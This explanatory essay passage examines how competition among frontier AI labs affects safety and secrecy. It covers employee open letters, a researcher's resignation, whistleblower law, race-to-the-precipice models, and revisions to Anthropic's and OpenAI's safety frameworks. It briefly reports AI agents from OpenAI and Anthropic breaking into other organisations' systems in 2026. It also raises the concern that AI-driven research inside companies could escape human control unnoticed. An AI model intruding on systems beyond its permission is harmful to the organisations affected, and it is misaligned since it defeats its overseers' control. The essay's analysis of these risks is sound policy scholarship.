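Two years later, a much larger group of employees signed a letter with their bosses' support. "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means using AI to do the research that produces better AI. The signers wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause, as The Decoder pointed out. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

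*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatures on launch day, lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost half worked at Anthropic, and the Google signers were a tiny share of that company's workforce. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as recruiters and sales staff, who may know little about how a lab trains or tests its models.

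Some signers' comments are more revealing than the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the speed of progress "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety", though he did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, had the impression that competition led every lab to minimise its work on catastrophic risks. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, thought safety received brief, well-intentioned attention before the race resumed.

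These comments support the claim that competition makes developers less careful, and they come from people at rival companies. But most describe a general pressure rather than specific decisions, such as a manager cancelling a particular test. Hadfield and the others may have seen such decisions and been unable to discuss them. They may also have been repeating an explanation popular throughout the industry, in which case a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than they appear.

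Only a few signers discussed secrecy. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about training, internal deployment and safeguards, because the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without that information. His colleague Brandon Houghton worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where few people could examine them.

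The companies' support makes the letter less independent than "Right to Warn". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A blogger, thezvi, reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, by which time it had 1,224 signatures. The companies had little to lose by supporting it, because a lab would not lose its position under an agreement that slowed everyone, and executives are more comfortable blaming competition than admitting to a bad decision. Their explanation may still be right, but these incentives are a reason not to treat the letter as an admission against the companies' interests.

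The signers are also a self-selected group, and employees who were happy with the pace of development had nothing equivalent to sign. On the other hand, 267 people withheld their names even though senior executives had signed. Some probably just value their privacy, but others may have thought speaking openly could still hurt their careers.

Staff have organised across companies on other subjects too. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers accused US officials of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military uses. They claimed the officials were making each company fear that the others would give in, which could work only if none of them knew where the others stood. In this case the alleged pressure came from a powerful customer.

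### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model and the one that uses the most computing power. On X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself and far exceed human abilities. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

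Coxon's criticism was narrower than that phrase suggests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. In an interview reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners as the pressure grew.

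So Coxon's testimony is a forecast about Anthropic's future conduct, and he released no documents to support an accusation about its past. He told Axios that he had spent only four months at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) refers to what he saw in three years at the lab, but those three years also included his work at OpenAI.

He seems to have had little to gain financially. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their equity vests, and he left before any of his did. He could still want attention or be mistaken, but he is less open to the usual suspicion that insiders make their company's product sound powerful in order to promote it.

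Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers chose moderate language in the press but expressed fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Outsiders can't check what they say in private, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as intended.

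Hubinger's probability is a personal judgement, and nobody has a good way to measure such a risk. His admission about the missing plan is stronger evidence, since he works on the problem. It also counts a little against the charge of secrecy, because he made it in public while still employed at the company. People can still disagree about whether continuing despite such a risk disregards ethics. A company might defend continuing by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, but Coxon thought that people in the industry used exaggerated fears of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

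ETV Bharat reported that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

### What protects people who speak up

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report serious dangers. It covers those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for a report, or use a contract to prevent one, if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

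- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
- The company has broken the rules that SB 53 sets for frontier developers.

These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

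SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in "Right to Warn" that ordinary protections apply only to illegal conduct, since an employee can report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. But it does not protect someone who goes to a journalist or posts on social media. Coxon probably wouldn't have qualified anyway, because his job was to train models, not to manage their risks. For the same reasons, SB 53 alone would not forbid every agreement like OpenAI's. A company could not stop its safety staff from reporting a qualifying danger to the attorney general, but the law would not prevent it from banning public criticism.

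Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and House members introduced a companion bill. The act would protect employees and contractors in any role who report a breach of federal law, a serious security weakness or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to the public. They could report to regulators, Congress or their employer, and could not sign away the protection in a contract.

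Companies can also publish their own rules for raising concerns, as OpenAI did in October 2024 after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The other six may have had good policies, but outsiders could not check them for restrictions like those at OpenAI, which became public only through a leak.

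## Theory: when competition rewards speed over caution, and when openness makes it worse

Several employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" thought competition was pushing labs to cut corners on safety. Race models help test that explanation by setting out the conditions under which a lab benefits from rushing, but they can't show that any particular lab has been careless. The models are mainly about carelessness, and they represent secrecy by how much competitors know about one another.

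Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out the best-known race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The basic race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't matter, because only the winner's AI gets built.

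A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without hatred, simply because a team has a lot to lose if a rival wins, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

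Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's lead. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options:

- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below s − D. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

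The leader wants to be as careful as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to undercut. It therefore stops where the two payoffs are equal:

s − D = (1 − e)s, which gives s = D/e.

If the lead is larger than e, this formula gives more than 1, so the leader chooses total safety. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, with the same cap, for the top two teams in a field of any size.

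Suppose the lead is 0.2. With e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Lowering e to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.5 and reduces the chance of disaster to 50%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worked out the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e)s, or 0.3 when e = 0.4. At that level the follower ties with the leader, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

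Both teams could do better by cooperating. With e = 0.4, if they agreed to raise their safety levels by 0.5 each, the leader would still win, the chance of disaster would drop from 50% to zero, and both teams' expected payoffs would double. But the follower would have a reason to cheat, because letting the leader win is worth 0.6 to it, while finishing first with a safety level just under 0.8 is worth almost 0.8. The agreement would probably fail unless someone could check that both teams were keeping to it.

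Both teams in this model take the danger into account, and no outcome is worse for either than a disaster. So taking large risks doesn't by itself prove that a lab's leaders care less about ethics than other people do. Critics could still blame them for joining the race, a decision the model leaves out.

### What rivals know about one another

The danger also depends on how much skill matters compared with neglecting safety. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the gaps between teams tend to be large, so a team can rarely win by skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

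| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When both capabilities are public, the teams give up a lot of safety if the gap between them is narrow, but have less reason to take risks if it is wide.

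Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more. Later in the paper, they acknowledge exceptions: when enmity is low and capabilities vary little, it can be safer for teams to know everything than for each to know only about itself. The last row of the table is one such case.

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. With µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. When all capabilities are public, the same change raises it from 42% to 67%. More competitors can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because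 only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, using a parameter called decisiveness to set how much a lead improves a team's odds. They find that public capabilities are riskier than private ones only when decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, public capabilities become riskier when decisiveness rises above 6, the level at which a team ahead by 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. They expect races to be less decisive early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end.

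Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without proof. The US Air Force believed that America was far behind, and America hurried to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so an honest disclosure might have prevented much of the haste. But the Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, did demonstrate capability, and it set off a close race in space. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The cases also involve governments, which don't answer to customers and courts as companies do.

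All these results are about what rivals learn. If a developer reports its capabilities in confidence to a regulator or an auditor, its competitors don't find out how close the race is. The information result therefore counts against some kinds of public disclosure, but not against outside inspection.

### When developers can watch and respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once, but real labs release new AI systems repeatedly and react to their competitors' releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to this because it lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In this model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research.

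If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, constant racing is not stable, because a disaster would end both firms' profits, which gives each a reason to hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

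This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, but it doesn't mean that firms will stop at a level of risk the public would accept. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, so they could keep racing even when the risk is far too large for everyone else.

Secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. This makes abandoning restraint more attractive, especially when the delay is long. This is a theoretical reason to want disclosure about internal deployment, at least among firms that are trying to hold back.

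This differs from the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities can raise the risk, mostly because of whether teams choose once or repeatedly. If they choose only once, learning that a rival is close can tempt them to cut corners, and they have no later chance to reward the rival's restraint. If they choose repeatedly, each can stay cautious as long as the other does, provided it would notice if the other stopped. The repeated version probably fits frontier labs better, except perhaps near the end of a race that one of them is about to win permanently.

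Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power labs put into capability research, the same progress takes 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

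The size of the gap depends heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of competition so that they choose to. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk explain little of that speed, so the prize for winning has to explain the rest. But labs might hurry mainly because they think the danger is far below 75%, in which case Gan's method overstates the role of competition.

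*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can help in some versions of the model, though in practice it would also leave fewer companies in control of the technology.

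### Openness about code, capabilities and safety

Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 report, later argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness among AI developers would probably do good in the short term by spreading useful technology. He also argued that it could make the final stage of a race more dangerous, because the leader's advantage shrinks if everyone has the same algorithms and code. In the formula s = D/e, cutting the lead D from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the safety level s.

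Bostrom gives the example of a developer that has a working AI but needs six more months to make it controllable. The developer can wait if it has a large lead, but in a close race it may lose its position to a less careful team. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one would go ahead without proper safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system is slower or less capable than the unsafe one.

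But openness can also reduce enmity. Teams that expect to share in the benefits have less reason to fear losing, and less enmity raises the safety level. If openness halves both the lead and the enmity, the two effects cancel out. Developers could also reduce enmity without publishing any code. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for example, applies the same race model to a promise by firms to share very large profits.

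Openness also has advantages that the formula leaves out. Bostrom thinks outside experts may be especially useful on safety, because developers get less objective feedback about a system's safety than about its capabilities and so can fool themselves about it more easily. Openness also helps keep power from concentrating, as Sutskever granted. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI, arguing in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

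Gan goes further and finds that complete openness would slow labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab immediately published its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so there would be no prize for being first. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, and the lab would bear all the risk it added. Bostrom worries instead about openness that narrows the gap between labs but leaves a prize to win. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave some research private, and that foreign rivals can read them. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either full secrecy or full openness, because it might produce a close race that still has a prize.

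What a developer is open about matters at least as much as how open it is. Bostrom judges different kinds of disclosure separately:

- Publishing scientific results and source code costs little while advanced AI is far off, but could intensify the race as it gets closer.
- Disclosing capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public to prepare, but it may also speed up competitors.
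- Sharing safety techniques and information about risks seems "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't give away too much else.
- Openness about values, goals and governance is generally welcome because it can build trust between competitors.

So the theory gives developers a respectable reason to withhold the architecture and training method of a model like GPT-4, but almost no reason to hide how they handle staff complaints or who decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

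Bostrom also considers a developer that starts out open and becomes closed when the risks grow. OpenAI took roughly this path, whether or not it planned to. But outsiders can't rely on a promise of openness that a company is free to withdraw, so early openness does little to reassure them about who will benefit later.

Sharing safety techniques doesn't remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's main example, requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on capability research lowers it to about 4%. A leader might gain more by attaching conditions to what it shares. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

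### The security case for secrecy

Some secrecy would be sensible even if labs weren't competing. Bostrom imagines a future in which someone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the environment, while defending against it remains extremely expensive. The more people have access to the technology, the more likely one of them is to release the organism, by accident or on purpose. If an AI model could provide the expertise needed, publishing its weights might raise the risk in the same way, and the developer couldn't recall the copies.

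If thieves or spies can take a leading lab's work, its lead is smaller than it looks, and it has less time to spend on precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. The risk of theft justifies strict protection of model weights and some research, even from people who mean well.

These arguments apply to technical details that would help someone copy or misuse a dangerous system, but not to most facts about whether a company ran the tests it promised. A full report on whether a system can help someone make biological weapons is a borderline case, since it could be useful to both a regulator and a terrorist. Giving vetted outsiders confidential access to such reports is probably the best solution.

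Competition can also cause secrecy that has nothing to do with misuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to encourage secrecy and so hinder public debate about the risks. American scientists, for example, published important work on fission while a bomb seemed a distant prospect, but began to conceal their results around 1940, when success looked more likely.

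### Whether caution has to cost a company the race

In the basic model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by only k units, the follower has to give up more safety to overtake, and the leader's safety level becomes D/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, lowering k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Lowering k to 0.2 raises it to 1, which is total safety.

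Many newer models also assume that caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for instance, describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. The argument depends on the explicit condition that alignment work slows the growth of capabilities. That is plausible for a six-month delay to finish testing, but less so for work that makes a model follow instructions reliably, since customers want that anyway.

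A company may not need to be first either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, discuss this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The first company to enter a market can secure scarce talent and make it inconvenient for customers to leave. But later ones can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies suggest that they often do better. The competition may also have no end point or single prize, in which case companies would still have a reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the leaders are close together.

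Competition can even make companies wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. Waiting is safer for the firm that waits but doesn't help the people on whom the rival tries out its product.

Even if caution slows a company down, the company may still benefit from it. Customers may buy fewer unsafe products or pay less for them, and a company that causes harm risks its reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues accept that these pressures encourage care but doubt they are strong enough in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use it. They compare this to a car whose faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as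 well as the driver.

Liability could make companies pay for harm to bystanders, and it should work fairly well for ordinary accidents. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and it may be hard to prove in court which AI model was responsible. Theoretical models of competition also depend on who bears the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety, which gives that developer a much stronger reason to be careful than if everyone shared the harm.

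People who are more optimistic about competition often talk about a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier can show that safe products sell, attract employees who care about safety, and set standards that its rivals have to match. It might also give regulators a working example to copy. The race models don't rule this out, because the basic model's prediction no longer holds if customers and employees reward safety enough that it stops being a competitive disadvantage.

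A race to the top needs transparency, since nobody can reward precautions they can't see. But companies could then compete to look safe, for example by publishing the tests their models pass and saying little about the others. Outside checks would make that harder. Opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight is one of the strategies that Askell and colleagues recommend. They also list five conditions that make cooperation between companies likelier:

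- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- A company gains little by letting the others down.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Frontier labs seem to meet these conditions only in part. Many of their leaders at least say publicly that a catastrophe would be a large loss shared by everyone. Trust is harder to establish, partly because developers can weaken their safety pledges after making them. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

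Even if the leading company does well by being careful, companies that are behind may see more to gain from taking risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a laboratory race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were losing.

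## Company documents: promises, late reports and changed commitments

Race models predict that a lab will take more care when it has a comfortable lead. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a safety framework that works in much the same way. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original September 2023 version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

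### How Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the change, tied certain dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards, including a set of protections against theft called the ASL-3 Security Standard. If a model in training became capable enough to need those protections and Anthropic didn't have them, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". In an extreme case it would delete a model's weights, though it expected temporary measures to be enough nearly always.

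Version 3.0, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies its promises of delay to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if either of these is true:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
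- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race models. In that case, Anthropic would have to explain itself publicly but wouldn't have to stop.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
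|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Use temporary measures, or pause training | Delay only in the two situations above |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate | Anthropic may go ahead if it publishes its reasons; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve |
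| A powerful model stays inside the company | Anthropic will "likely" share test details with the US government | Anthropic will publish a discussion within 30 days of deciding that the model adds significant risk |

As the second row shows, the old pledge already had an exception for rivals in a footnote, and people still disagree about how to read the policy as a whole. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the earlier text was clearly presented as unconditional. I think that's fair for the main text. The footnote makes the change smaller than the headlines suggested, but before February 2026 Anthropic would have had to point to a particular rival's conduct to justify lowering its safeguards, whereas now it would delay only in special cases.

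Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that it was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

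The ambiguity of the thresholds doesn't explain much by itself, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could pause sooner. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The security argument is stronger, because a promise nobody can keep has little value. But in the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace if careful ones pause while others continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave TIME much the same explanation, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

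By its own account, Anthropic weakened the pledge because of competition, but it also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It may have been honest in withdrawing a promise it expected to break, or it may have removed a constraint just before the constraint became burdensome. The documents fit both explanations. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely considered its commitments broken.

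The same revision made Anthropic more open. The company must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. Outside reviewers must comment publicly on a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The revision therefore supports the claim that competition weakens promises of caution, but counts against the claim that it makes companies more secretive.

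### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had made room for rivals ten months earlier. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and added an exception. If another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it:

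- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause but, at that point in the article, quoted only the sentence about adjusting requirements and not the conditions, which make the clause considerably less alarming.

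These conditions still have weaknesses. A lab with almost no safeguards could lead two labs with this clause to weaken theirs towards its level, although the two couldn't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when a dangerous model is already available, since one more adds little risk. And OpenAI can't rigorously confirm a rival's safeguards if the rival keeps them secret.

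OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under this clause, so the clause is evidence only of what the company might do. Another passage may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much difference this made, so competitors' behaviour could affect routine decisions without outsiders knowing.

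OpenAI also weakened the framework in a way it didn't link to rivals. It stopped tracking whether models could be dangerously persuasive, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles persuasion through its product rules.

The Decoder noted in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model releases. Automation can make reviews faster without making them worse, but critics of racing would expect a company to need faster reviews to keep up with its releases.

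Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card the day before it announced its revised framework. GPT-4.1 was one of three prominent models in 2025 whose safety documents were published late or not at all.

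| Model | Release | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card in mid-April | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It wasn't a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | No public explanation from the company |

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. It told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published the card before then, but it had made the "experimental" model free to everyone within about a week of launch, so the label did little to limit who was exposed to any risk.

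OpenAI's explanation depends on what counts as a frontier model. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". If GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, OpenAI kept its promise, but OpenAI also decides which models qualify. The announcement listed deep research, a tool for writing long reports, as an example of past good practice, but OpenAI had published that tool's system card about three weeks after releasing it in early February 2025.

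xAI had signed an international agreement in Seoul in 2024, which committed companies to be publicly transparent about how they manage severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but the public waited six weeks for the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the delay. They worked for competitors, and OpenAI had left out a system card itself three months earlier, but the facts weren't in dispute.

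These cases are good evidence of secrecy towards the public, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of carelessness, because a company can test a model properly and write up the results late. Competition is a possible explanation, but a surprising one if the tests were complete, since finishing the document would have delayed the launch by perhaps a few days. Either the companies were unwilling to accept even a short delay or they didn't think the document was important.

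By 2026 the rules had become stricter. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, so a developer that reports late can break the law as well as its own promise. The law still leaves companies some choice over how much detail to give. OpenAI has written a separate governance framework explaining how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Two days before it began releasing its model Astra, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that the model had reached Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a fixed schedule, but has promised to discuss any significantly more capable model when it releases one.

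### Models that stay inside the company

A system card published on release day doesn't show how long the company has already been using the model. Stix and colleagues predicted that the most capable models would appear first inside AI companies, and they worried about two outcomes in particular. AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress until people lost control of it, with no one outside the company aware of the danger. Or a company could gain enormous economic and political power without the public noticing.

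Part of that prediction now looks right. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the company. This supports the claim that AI is becoming part of the process that produces better AI. It doesn't mean that Anthropic has a secret model far ahead of its products, because a public model could write the code too.

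The safety frameworks partly cover disclosure of internal use. Anthropic's promise to publish within 30 days covers, at a minimum, any internal model that it uses for large-scale research without human involvement. This clearly improves on version 2.2, under which the public might have learned nothing. Stix and colleagues wanted a system card before internal use begins. Thirty days could be a long time if the model is accelerating research, and the period starts only when Anthropic decides that the model meets the criteria. OpenAI's framework applies to important AI agents that only its staff use, but the company promises public disclosure for "major deployments" without saying whether those include internal ones.

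Holding back a release can make this problem worse. If a company decides a model isn't safe enough for customers but lets its staff use it, the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen grows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools. This should help OpenAI notice if a model misbehaves, but it doesn't tell outsiders which models the company is using or for what.

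### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, even though slowing down put the companies at some disadvantage.

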